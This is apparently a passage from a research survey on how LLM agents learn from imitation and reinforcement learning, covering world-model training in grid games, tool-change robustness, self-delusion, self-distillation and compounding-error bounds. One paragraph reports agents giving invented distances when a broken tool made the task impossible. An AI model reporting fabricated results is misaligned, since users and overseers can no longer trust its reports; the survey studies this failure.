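The model first plays the game with the coordinates in its prompt. Before each answer, it must describe the current board, plan its moves and write out the board it expects afterwards. In the prompt's example, the player is directly above a box, and the target is diagonally below the box to the right. The player pushes the box down, level with the target, then moves left and down to reach the box's left side. The expected board shows the player, the box and the target in a row, so one push to the right would put the box on the target.

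A small model gets many of these descriptions wrong. The researchers' software replaces both the description and the prediction with the true boards from the game but leaves the model's chosen moves as they were. The model then trains on the corrected text by ordinary next-token prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_W(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i M_i}\sum_i M_i \log p_\theta(\tau_i \mid \tau_{<i})$$

Here $\tau$ is the record of a game, and $M_i$ is 1 for tokens in the reasoning and the answer and 0 for all other tokens. The reasoning now includes the true boards, so the model learns to produce them. The moves don't need to be good, because even a bad move shows how the game responds. RL begins only after this stage.

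These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, in per cent:

| Training | Sokoban Pass@1 | Sokoban Pass@8 | FrozenLake Pass@1 | FrozenLake Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 47.3 | 17.2 | 49.2 |
| Ordinary RL | 25.6 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 30.7 |
| RL with coordinates | 52.7 | 53.9 | 27.6 | 34.8 |
| SPA | 59.8 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 75.0 |

On Sokoban, SPA reached a Pass@1 of 59.8%, and coordinates alone account for about four-fifths of its advantage over ordinary RL. Learning to predict the board mattered more for Pass@8, raising it by another 15.6 points. On FrozenLake, the coordinates did little, and prediction training added over 43 points to Pass@1. The pattern was the same with a different RL algorithm, where prediction training added 1.7 points on Sokoban and 42.8 on FrozenLake. One possible reason is that a Sokoban player mostly needs to know where things are, while a FrozenLake player also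 has to learn what a move is likely to do.

Several checks support the idea that the model benefits from training on true predictions. When the boards were excluded from the training loss, the extra stage brought no improvement. Training the model on its own uncorrected descriptions gave a Pass@1 of 39.2% on Sokoban, worse than using coordinates without prediction training. Training on games with random moves and a fixed sentence in place of reasoning gave a Pass@1 of only 20.2%.

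Straight after prediction training, the model predicted the next board correctly 31.9% of the time. This rose only to about 47% during RL, so the model never became an accurate simulator. Its success rate before RL also dropped, to 8.3%. Prediction training still seems to have given RL a starting point from which the agent wasted less effort. On Sokoban, SPA agents visited fewer different positions than ordinary RL agents (25 instead of 40), but a far larger share of those positions lay on a route to a solution.

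The method needs a simulator that reveals the true state, which a shopping site or a kitchen doesn't provide. Chen and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, on models of at most three billion parameters. The training carried over only weakly to harder puzzles. After training on small boards with one box, the agent solved 0.9% of larger boards with two boxes, compared with 0.1% for the baseline. SPA also improved a small model's results on ALFWorld from 30.4% to 52.1%, even though the researchers had classed that environment as familiar. Learning to predict an action's effects may therefore help agents in general, not just with unfamiliar text.

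Other work has similar findings. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* reports that models trained first on their own experience scored higher than other models after the same RL. One version of this early training teaches the model what its actions lead to. Zhang (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, found that a similar approach beat other training methods on search and mathematical reasoning, which are much closer to ordinary text than Sokoban is.

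### When the tools change

The grid games were unfamiliar because of the models' pretraining data. Later training can also narrow a model's experience. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in a setting they call OpenAgent. They trained an agent to use one set of tools, then changed the questions, the tools, the tools' outputs or the whole subject.

The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, had to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools. To find a place from its phone number, for example, it had to get the name with one tool and then use another to turn the name into coordinates. The researchers replaced the real names and numbers with random ones so the model could not answer from memory. One version learned by imitating 6,050 correct solutions, and another by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers in the right format. Without this training, the model answered 29.3% of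 the 880 test questions correctly.

The table gives each agent's percentage accuracy at the end of training. Where the researchers altered three tools one at a time, it shows the average.

| Part changed | Change | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Question | Reworded | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Question | Surrounded by irrelevant chat | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Tools | Name replaced by random characters | 65.2 | 86.0 |
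| Tools | Old name given to a tool with a different job | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Tools | Adult ticket discount changed from 0.5 to 0.1 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Tools | Order of lookups reversed | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Replies | Empty result | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Replies | Error message naming a replacement tool | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Subject | Medical registration instead of places | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Both agents coped when the researchers renamed a field in the tool-call format or had the tools reply in loose text instead of a strict data format. The imitation agent had more trouble when a tool's name no longer matched its function. Lv and colleagues conclude that imitation tied the agent's actions to tool names, while RL encouraged the agent to read the tools' descriptions.

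In one logged case, the imitation agent had to recover a full ticket price from a discounted price of 18.8. It correctly wrote that the discount factor was now 0.1 and that it should divide by 0.1, which gives 188. But it answered 94, which comes from dividing by 0.2, a factor used for children's tickets in training.

The agents also differed when a tool returned an error because it now required mode 3 instead of mode 2. The RL agent repeated the call with mode 3. The imitation agent interpreted the message as being about which of two places was the main one, and went to look up a phone number. It had trained only on solutions in which every call worked, so its training had never required it to learn from an error message.

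The RL agent coped better with unfamiliar tools than with unfamiliar ways of asking, however. When the researchers surrounded the question with chat, such as a story about finding the phone number in some old notes, its score fell 30 points and ended up well below the imitation agent's.

Both agents did worst when the order of the lookups changed, the clearest case of a new combination of familiar parts. The documentation stated the new order, but the agents often followed the old one. After 600 steps of training, the imitation agent answered 81.6% of the original questions but only 15.1% of the reversed ones, fewer than the untrained model's 20.2%. After 200 more steps, its score on the reversed questions was 39.7%, so the size of this drop depends heavily on when training stops.

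Neither agent was good at recognising that a task had become impossible. When the distance tool broke and no other tool could replace it, the imitation agent still reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The RL agent acknowledged the failure in one run but assumed a distance of 10,000 metres, and in another run it correctly declined to answer. Every question in training had an answer, so neither agent had been trained to decline.

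Lv and colleagues' fix, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, adds disturbances to the imitation data. Thirty percent of the training material contains one of three problems: an unexpected reply followed by a correction, a fatal error followed by a refusal, or tools with altered names and descriptions. Before the fix, a misleading tool name reduced the fully trained imitation agent's accuracy by 50.4% of its original value. Afterwards the loss was 4.1%. The loss from messages that redirected the agent to another tool fell from 45.3% to 5.3%, and refusals after fatal errors rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. The agent still answered most of the solvable questions, so it was not simply refusing everything.

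Training on one kind of disturbance mainly repaired the weakness it resembled. An agent trained only on examples of fatal errors refused 99.2% of the time, but still lost 38.9% of its accuracy when names were misleading. An agent trained only on unexpected replies handled redirection well but almost never refused. This suggests the fix works largely by bringing likely disturbances into the training distribution. That is useful to developers who can predict the disturbances, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent will adapt to ones nobody predicted. Training excluded the specific changes used in the test but included the same general types.

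It is also unclear whether the fix helps with reversed lookups. The paper's summary reports a gain on that test, but the losses it gives for the unmodified agent match the detailed results for the medical questions rather than those for reversed lookups.

Lv and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated part of the study with a live map service instead of their simulated distance tool, so the simulated replies don't seem to have caused the results. However, the results are from one fairly small model, and a larger one might keep more of its general reading ability after narrow training.

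### Changes in the middle of a game

Outside an experiment, several things may change at once while the agent is working. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a grid puzzle to test this on larger models. They say most agent tests have a "clean interface", with stable rules, reliable observations and a clear goal, and their puzzle breaks these assumptions.

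The player must collect three key fragments and then open a door. It sees only the five-by-five area around it, and up to 20% of the symbols in that area may be wrong. Up to 10% of its moves fail. Some cells stay undetermined until the player uses energy to reveal them. Others are rule tiles, whose behaviour is not described in the prompt. If the player has plenty of energy, a rule tile has a 50% chance of producing a key, but if energy is low and a hazard is nearby, the tile becomes another hazard.

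The game also changes as it goes on. Hazards spread, and every 25 steps the "weather" may alter how reliable moves are and how fast energy drains. Every 50 steps the player may jump to another part of the grid. After 100 steps the player's abilities change, so that moving becomes less reliable or looking around uses more energy, as might happen when a developer updates an agent's tools. The prompt includes a warning that observations may be misleading and that the environment can shift, but doesn't explain how.

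Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran 50 games at each of three grid sizes. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers stress that the models' ranking changes with grid size and that a weaker model can beat a stronger one. With 50 games, however, a success rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so chance could produce many of these reversals. Qwen3's collapse is too large for chance to explain, but Qwen3 was also the only model they ran without extended reasoning.

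The highest achievable score may be below 100%. A standard board starts with two visible keys, so the player usually has to get the third from a rule tile or an undetermined cell. If there are two rule tiles and no other source of keys, even a perfect player with plenty of energy will get nothing from either tile a quarter of the time.

The test of changing abilities was probably weaker than it sounds, because the player's abilities didn't change until step 100. The four stronger models' winning games averaged between 23 and 85 steps, depending on the model and grid, so many wins must have come before the change, and some before the first jump at step 50.

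Pezeshkpour and Hruschka switched off all the disturbances, then turned them back on one at a time to find out which ones hurt performance. Some apparently made the game easier. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped across the grid every ten steps, perhaps because the jumps reduced the exploring it had to do, and moderate noise seemed to help both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. But each result comes from five games, so a single win changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

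The records of the models' actions are more informative because they cover every step of the main games. The four stronger models tended to look around and reveal cells early on, then mostly moved. GPT-5 mini did the most early searching and needed the fewest steps when it won, although it often had a lower success rate than the others. Qwen3 searched little. It used much of its energy early on trying out tiles, and because rule tiles are more dangerous when energy is low, its experiments became riskier as the game went on.

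## Why predicting an expert's actions is not the same as choosing one's own

A model can predict its training data perfectly and still be a poor agent. Imitation learning trains a model to predict what an expert will do next, and software then executes the prediction as the agent's own action. This works well if the expert and the agent see the same things. If the expert saw something the agent can't see, the expert's actions carry information about it that the agent's own actions don't.

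### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows the problem in a simple game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of many such games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew.

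Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box that the player opens and $o$ the result, which is $+1$ for the prize and $-1$ for the frog. The records follow these probabilities:

$$P(\theta = 1) = P(\theta = 2) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(a = \theta \mid \theta) = 1$$

A model that has learned them is a perfect predictor of the expert's games. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

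$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{1 \cdot \frac{1}{2}}{1 \cdot \frac{1}{2} + 0 \cdot \frac{1}{2}} = 1$$

so the model predicts the prize with certainty, and it is always right.

Now suppose the model plays. It has no information about the boxes, so it picks one at random, say box 1. This choice enters its record of the game just as the expert's choice did, so the same calculation again gives a probability of 1, although the true probability is 1/2. The model has treated its own action as evidence about the hidden state of the world, an error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

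The correct calculation uses the do-operator, a notation from the theory of causation. Writing $do(a)$ means that something outside the recorded process set the action to $a$. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, for example, but pushing the needle down with a finger is not. The model's blind choice is like the finger, because the position of the prize had no influence on it. The probabilities of $\theta$ therefore stay as they were:

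$$P(\theta = 1 \mid do(a = 1)) = P(\theta = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

$$P(o = +1 \mid do(a = 1)) = \sum_\theta P(o = +1 \mid \theta, a = 1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This calculation requires knowing what causes what. If a host instead waits for the player to choose a box and then puts the prize in it, the choice determines where the prize is, and the prediction of 1 is correct. The records would look the same in both games, so the model could not learn from them which calculation to use, however many it studied.

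The error doesn't lower the agent's score in a single round, because no blind player can win more than half the time. It matters when the agent acts on the prediction, for instance by betting on the result, or when it has more turns.

### Ignoring bad results

Ortega and colleagues' next example, which has more turns, is a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert usually knows which arm is best, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates this expert has to play without being told which arm is best.

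Suppose that the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any one of the other arms, change by these factors:

$$\text{conditioning:}\quad \frac{0.6}{0.1} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{intervening:}\quad \frac{0.25}{0.75} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If the agent conditions on its choice of arm 3, it treats that choice as a recommendation from the expert, which multiplies the odds in favour of arm 3 by six. The loss then divides those odds by only three, so they double even though the agent lost.

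Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. In one run with conditioning, the agent pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds and won five times. It settled on arm 2 in another run and on arm 1 in the third. With intervention, the agent was pulling mostly arm 1 by the end of every run. These runs illustrate the effect but don't measure its size. They are also more repetitive than the stated rule should produce, because an imitator of this expert would pull an arm other than its favourite 40% of the time.

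Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call the same behaviour latching, and list reports of it from self-driving research, where models kept repeating their last steering, braking or accelerating action. They simulated a five-armed machine for 2,000 rounds. An imitator trained on recordings matched the expert with some settings, but with others it stuck to its first random choice and was right only one time in five. A small change in the noise could switch it from one result to the other. The odds above may explain why. If the feedback were wrong 10% of the time instead of 25%, a loss would divide the odds by nine, outweighing the factor of six.

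Learners that treated their own actions as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this result, provided that the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the agent can recover from its early mistakes. A gambler can always recover by trying another arm, but a Sokoban player sometimes can't.

Better prediction of the expert reduces compounding error, in which an agent's mistakes lead it into situations missing from its training data. But it doesn't reduce self-delusion, which occurs in the prize-or-frog game even though the model already predicts the expert perfectly.

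One remedy is to keep the expert present during training. The model chooses a box, and the expert then names the box they would have opened. Training raises the model's probability for the expert's box, but the game continues with the model's own choice. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching and show that it leads the model to treat its past actions as interventions. Recordings can't replace the expert. If the expert opened box 1 in a recorded game and the model picks box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was somewhere else in that game.

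### The three-card game

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a related fault that can occur even when nothing about the world is hidden. It affects agents built by conditioning on success. The model trains on records of good and bad games, each beginning with a marker for its outcome. To get good play, the software starts a new game with the marker for success, and the model predicts what a player who went on to win would have done.

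In the three-card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, but starting with a diamond and later choosing a heart always loses. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. A diamond is therefore the best first card only if the player follows it with two more.

Suppose that the records come from players who choose every card at random. After a first diamond, such a player wins only a quarter of the time, because the next two cards must both be diamonds. After a first heart, the player wins half the time. Among the winners, the share who started with a diamond is

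$$P(\diamondsuit \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{4}}{\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

An agent that imitates the winners will therefore start with the worse card two-thirds of the time. Yet if it starts with a diamond, it always wins, because every winner who started with a diamond played two more, and the agent does the same. Its first choice reflects the random players' 1/4 chance of winning after a diamond, although its own chance is 1.

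Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The agent chooses its current action as if a less competent player would choose the later ones, so it tends to avoid plans that need several good moves in a row. A larger model or more records of the same players wouldn't help, because 1/3 correctly describes what those players did when they won.

Self-delusion is a mistake about a settled fact, such as where the prize is, whereas predictor-policy incoherence is a mistake about who will make the remaining choices. In the three-card game, the agent sees every card, so it knows as much as any other player.

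The mistake shrinks if developers let the agent play, keep the games it wins and train the model on those. After the first conditioning, the agent chooses diamond and heart in the ratio 1:2. From then on, a diamond always wins and a heart wins half the time, so each further round of conditioning doubles the odds of a diamond:

| Rounds of conditioning | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
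|---|---|---|
| 0 (random play) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 5 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

The first round improves the agent's overall results but makes its choice of opening card worse than random. The second round only brings its chance of choosing the right opening card back to even.

Douglas and colleagues measure incoherence by how much one more round would change the policy. If $\mathcal{G}(\pi)$ is the policy that results from conditioning $\pi$ on success, the incoherence is

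$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_{s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(a \mid s)\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they match. For a fully coherent policy, learning that it will succeed would not change the prediction of its next action.

### Retraining on the model's own actions

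Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated conditioning leads to an optimal policy in the limit, and that incoherence falls to zero. In a game with a single move, each round multiplies an action's probability by its chance of success, so that after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, P(\text{win} \mid a)^k$$

and the best action eventually crowds out the rest. For longer games, the proof works backwards. The last moves become optimal first, and earlier moves then gain or lose probability according to how well the game goes when the agent finishes it properly.

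The proof assumes a game of fixed length with finitely many states and actions. The agent sees the whole state, and its only reward is a win or a loss at the end. The original players must give every action some probability in every state, because a winning move that nobody tries can't appear in the winning games. Each round of training must also reproduce the winners' behaviour exactly, as if it had unlimited data.

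Even under these assumptions, convergence can be slow. If one move wins 51% of the time and another 50%, it takes about 111 rounds to go from an even split to choosing the better move 90% of the time.

Retraining removes self-delusion faster. In the expert's games, the action depends on the hidden fact, and the model learns

$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a)$$

In the model's own games, the action is independent of the hidden fact, so $P(\theta \mid a)$ is simply $P(\theta)$. A model that trains on those games learns

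$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)$$

which is what the do-operator gives. In the prize-or-frog game, half of the model's own choices reveal a frog, and it learns to predict the prize with a probability of 1/2. The hidden fact must be set afresh for each game, independently of the agent's choice, and the results must be real. Douglas and colleagues' formal treatment covers only hidden facts that the expert observes in a single step.

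A model needs to learn from the real results of its actions. Ortega and colleagues point out that training a model on its own text only confirms its delusions. Seeing what is inside a thousand real boxes would correct a model's error about where the prize is, but training on a thousand invented stories in which it opens a box and finds the prize would strengthen that error.

Retraining also doesn't supply the missing fact. The agent's prediction is now correct, but it still opens the wrong box half the time.

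Douglas and colleagues tested retraining with a simulated padlock that has 15 on-off switches. The player flips one switch per turn, and the padlock opens when the switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, but the last five changed. The training games came from experts who knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 flips. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could learn the first ten digits from these games but not the last five. It also learned that the padlock opens once an expert has finished with the last switches, because experts flip those switches only to match the code.

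The researchers then trained the model on games it had played itself, with the failed ones marked. Delusion, measured as the divergence between the model's predicted chance that the padlock would open and the correct chance, fell from 1.386 to 0.177. The starting value is the natural logarithm of 4, which this measure gives when a model is certain of something that has a one-in-four chance of being true.

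The model's play hardly improved, with the padlock opened in 16.3% of games before retraining and 17.1% afterwards. A player could set the first ten switches correctly and then flip each of the five unknown switches once. This would try six of the 32 possible combinations and open the padlock 18.75% of the time. Both versions of the model may have done little more than this. The experiment is good evidence that retraining corrects an agent's predictions, but weak evidence that better predictions improve its search. Training on expert games was still useful, because a model trained only on random play opened the padlock in 0.05% of games.

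The researchers tested incoherence by training a small model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses. They conditioned it on winning and had it play against random opponents, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After two rounds of retraining, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first. When it moved second, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it had always moved first in the retraining games. However, its incoherence when moving first fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees a decline only in the limit, but the experiment doesn't show that greater coherence caused the better scores.

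### When the argument applies

Self-delusion can arise only when the expert was influenced by a fact hidden from the imitator. A Sokoban player sees the whole board, so the theory does not explain why language models play Sokoban badly. Imitating a search program worked fairly well in Sokoban.

The error also shrinks as observations become more informative. Suppose the agent in the prize-or-frog game gets a hint that is right 90% of the time, and follows it. The model still predicts the prize with certainty, but the true chance is now 90%, so its prediction is off by 10 percentage points instead of 50. Ortega and colleagues accept that in many domains the observations are informative enough to make the effect negligible. They expect trouble mainly where observations are ambiguous and the agent can't collect more.

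A stronger objection is that current agents learn through reinforcement learning (RL) as well as imitation. RL is very similar to the retraining in Douglas and colleagues' proof, and they suggest that such training may improve models partly by reducing both faults. If so, a theory about pure predictors describes today's agents better before RL than after it. But RL covers only the tasks that developers train on, and neither proof addresses whether the correction carries over to other tasks.

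Some newer training methods also bring back a teacher that has information the student lacks. In on-policy self-distillation, a model writes an answer, and a copy of the model, given the correct solution, scores each token. The model then trains to match the copy's probabilities. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) counts more than two hundred works in this field and lists tool-using agents as one of its two largest branches.

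Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that such a teacher can do harm. They first took a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and had it write answers to mathematics problems, either with or without the solution in view. They then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. The scores on four sets of mathematics problems, in per cent, were:

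| Training answers | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Written without the solution | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Every training answer was correct, but those written with the solution in view contained far fewer expressions of doubt. In a sample of 100 problems, words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" appeared about 9 times per answer with the solution in view and 183 times without it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the training taught the model a confident style that depends on information it won't have later. The answers written with the solution in view were also about a sixth as long, so some of the damage may have come from learning to work through problems in less detail.

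The researchers next let the model write its own answers while an informed copy scored them. The model's AIME24 score fell by about 40% of its original value, whereas ordinary RL raised the score from 54.7% to 56.0%. A similar method quickly improved scores in chemistry, so using an informed copy isn't always harmful. Kim and colleagues suggest that confident shortcuts work well on a narrow range of tasks but badly on new problems that differ from the training problems.

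This result is compatible with counterfactual teaching, in which the model also acts for itself while an informed expert corrects it, because that method guarantees only that the model will match the average of what the expert would do across all the hidden facts that fit the model's observations. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same limit for self-distillation. Matching that average can be a poor strategy. Suppose a player in the prize-or-frog game could pay a small fee to look inside a box. A player who doesn't know where the prize is should often pay, but the expert, who already knows, never would, so a model taught by the expert would never learn to look. RL could teach the model to look, because players who look win more often.

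*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a student learns nothing from a teacher that always succeeds. A correct answer is any string of ten identical binary digits, and the student writes digits at random, so it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher sees the student's finished attempt and would repeat its last digit ten times. But the student has to choose each digit before the last one is determined. Averaged over both possible last digits, the teacher's advice at each position is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is how the student already writes.

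*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tool-using agents that handled retail customers or planned trips. The more the informed teacher's behaviour differed from the student's at the start, the worse the student tended to do after training, though there were exceptions.

### Evidence from language models

For a chatbot, actions and observations are both text, so it can easily treat one as the other. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, a name in that position was usually written by someone who knew who the author was. The model may therefore treat its own guess as knowledge and continue writing about Maxwell.

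No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test this mechanism directly in a large language model. The informed-teacher studies involve a hidden fact, but they measure answer quality, not whether a model treats its own guess as evidence.

The closest experiment is by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again, sometimes with advice attributed to another model. In half the conditions, the second prompt showed Gemma's first answer, and in the rest it showed "xx" instead. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice carried no information, showing Gemma its first answer made it overconfident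 by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the answer hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right.

This looks like self-delusion, since the model's own answer adds no new information. But the effect disappeared in another test, where the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. Gemma changed its answer 33.2% of the time when that answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Another model's answer is useful evidence, yet Gemma gave weight only to its own. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a drive for consistency. The original choice also wasn't blind, because Gemma had some information about the cities.

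Another test fits the claim that informative observations protect against the error. The researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, which it could easily check, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma corrected the answer 74.5% of the time. But the model also has to be able to use the information. When the prompt listed the latitudes of 400 invented cities, Gemma changed its answer 17.2% of the time with its first answer visible and 33.2% with it hidden, about the same difference as for real cities.

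A model can also repeat its mistakes when it has all the facts it needs, as in a task where models looked up numbers and kept a running total. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which used this task, reports that errors in a model's record of a long task lead to further errors, and that showing the model less of its history helps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering, so it probably has a different cause from self-delusion.

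Researchers could test this directly with the two boxes. They would have a model choose a box without looking inside and ask it how likely that box is to contain the prize, then compare its answer with the one it gives when someone who has looked inside makes the choice. A current model would probably answer 1/2 after its own choice, because the puzzle is easy to reason about in words. Researchers would learn more by putting a blind guess in the middle of a long task and seeing whether the agent later checks it.

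## How small action errors grow over a task

Self-delusion requires a fact hidden from the imitator. But an imitator that sees everything the expert saw can still fail, because its own small mistakes change the situations it later faces. Suppose a model learns to steer from recordings of a driver who never leaves the middle of the lane. The model copies the driver almost perfectly, but then drifts half a metre to the left. None of the recordings show how to steer from there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, and the car may drift further. How this compounding error grows depends heavily on whether the actions are discrete, like words, or continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel.

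### The quadratic bound

Suppose that an imitator chooses the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert met, and that each step of the task can cost at most 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that two of them had published a year earlier. If $J$ is the expected cost over $T$ steps, $\pi^*$ the expert and $\hat\pi$ the imitator, then

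$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the extra cost would be $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the first figure to 40 and the second to 0.2.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short explanation of the square. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the imitator is completely lost from then on, it fails on that step and all the later ones, which makes $T-t+1$ steps in total. The expected loss is therefore

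$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \min(T,\; T^2\epsilon)$$

For the 100-step task, this sum is about 4.9, roughly half the bound. About 90% of attempts contain no mistake, and the rest lose 51 steps on average.

Text can behave in a similar way. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each symbol of a sequence from the one before. In training the previous symbol is always correct, but in use it is the model's own output. The example's formula describes a chain in which one mistake makes every later symbol wrong, until a second mistake happens to put them right again. The expected number of wrong symbols is

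$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

which is about 4.7 for the same length and error rate.

The quadratic bound assumes a given error rate and doesn't specify how many demonstrations an imitator needs to reach it. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in the original example of quadratic growth, an imitator can match the expert perfectly by copying a single demonstration.

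### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. The learner first trains on recordings of the expert. It then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The learner adds these labelled situations to the earlier data, retrains on everything, and repeats the cycle. In the driving example, the data soon include a car half a metre too far left, along with the expert's correction. The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor learner doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach. In their tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

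Counterfactual teaching works in much the same way, except that the expert knows something the learner doesn't. Here the expert and the learner see the same things, and the expert's labels only fill gaps in the data.

DAgger's guarantee replaces one factor of $T$ with a quantity $u$:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $u$ is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The error rate $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest any single policy available to the learner could achieve on the situations from all $N$ rounds. The last term doesn't grow with the length of the task. If the expert needs at most three extra steps to recover from a wrong action, the main term for the 100-step task is $3 \times 100 \times 0.001 = 0.3$. But not even an expert can retrieve a Sokoban box from a corner, so in that case $u$ can be as large as the number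 of steps remaining, and the bound is quadratic again.

The guarantee also requires the expert to be available in every round, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. A single policy must be able to fit the wider range of situations, which a small model may not manage even if it copies the expert's route well. Finally, the proof assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true for large neural networks.

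Some such conditions are unavoidable. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case a learner's loss grows with $T^2$ even if it can question the expert during training, because it may later reach situations it never visited, where it knows neither the expert's choice nor the effects of its own actions. If the learner has a complete model of the environment and the expert is deterministic, their method reduces this growth from $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$, a factor of ten for a task of 100 steps. This gives some theoretical support for teaching an agent how its environment behaves, as Chen and colleagues did with Sokoban, although they followed it with RL rather than imitation.

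### When a longer task costs nothing extra

For discrete actions, the quadratic bound turns out to be too pessimistic under fairly common conditions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitators that train with the log-loss, the same penalty on the probability of the correct token that language models use. Suppose the learner picks from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies after seeing $n$ demonstrations, and the total reward for an attempt lies between 0 and $R$. With $J$ now standing for expected reward, the imitator's shortfall is, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

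$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

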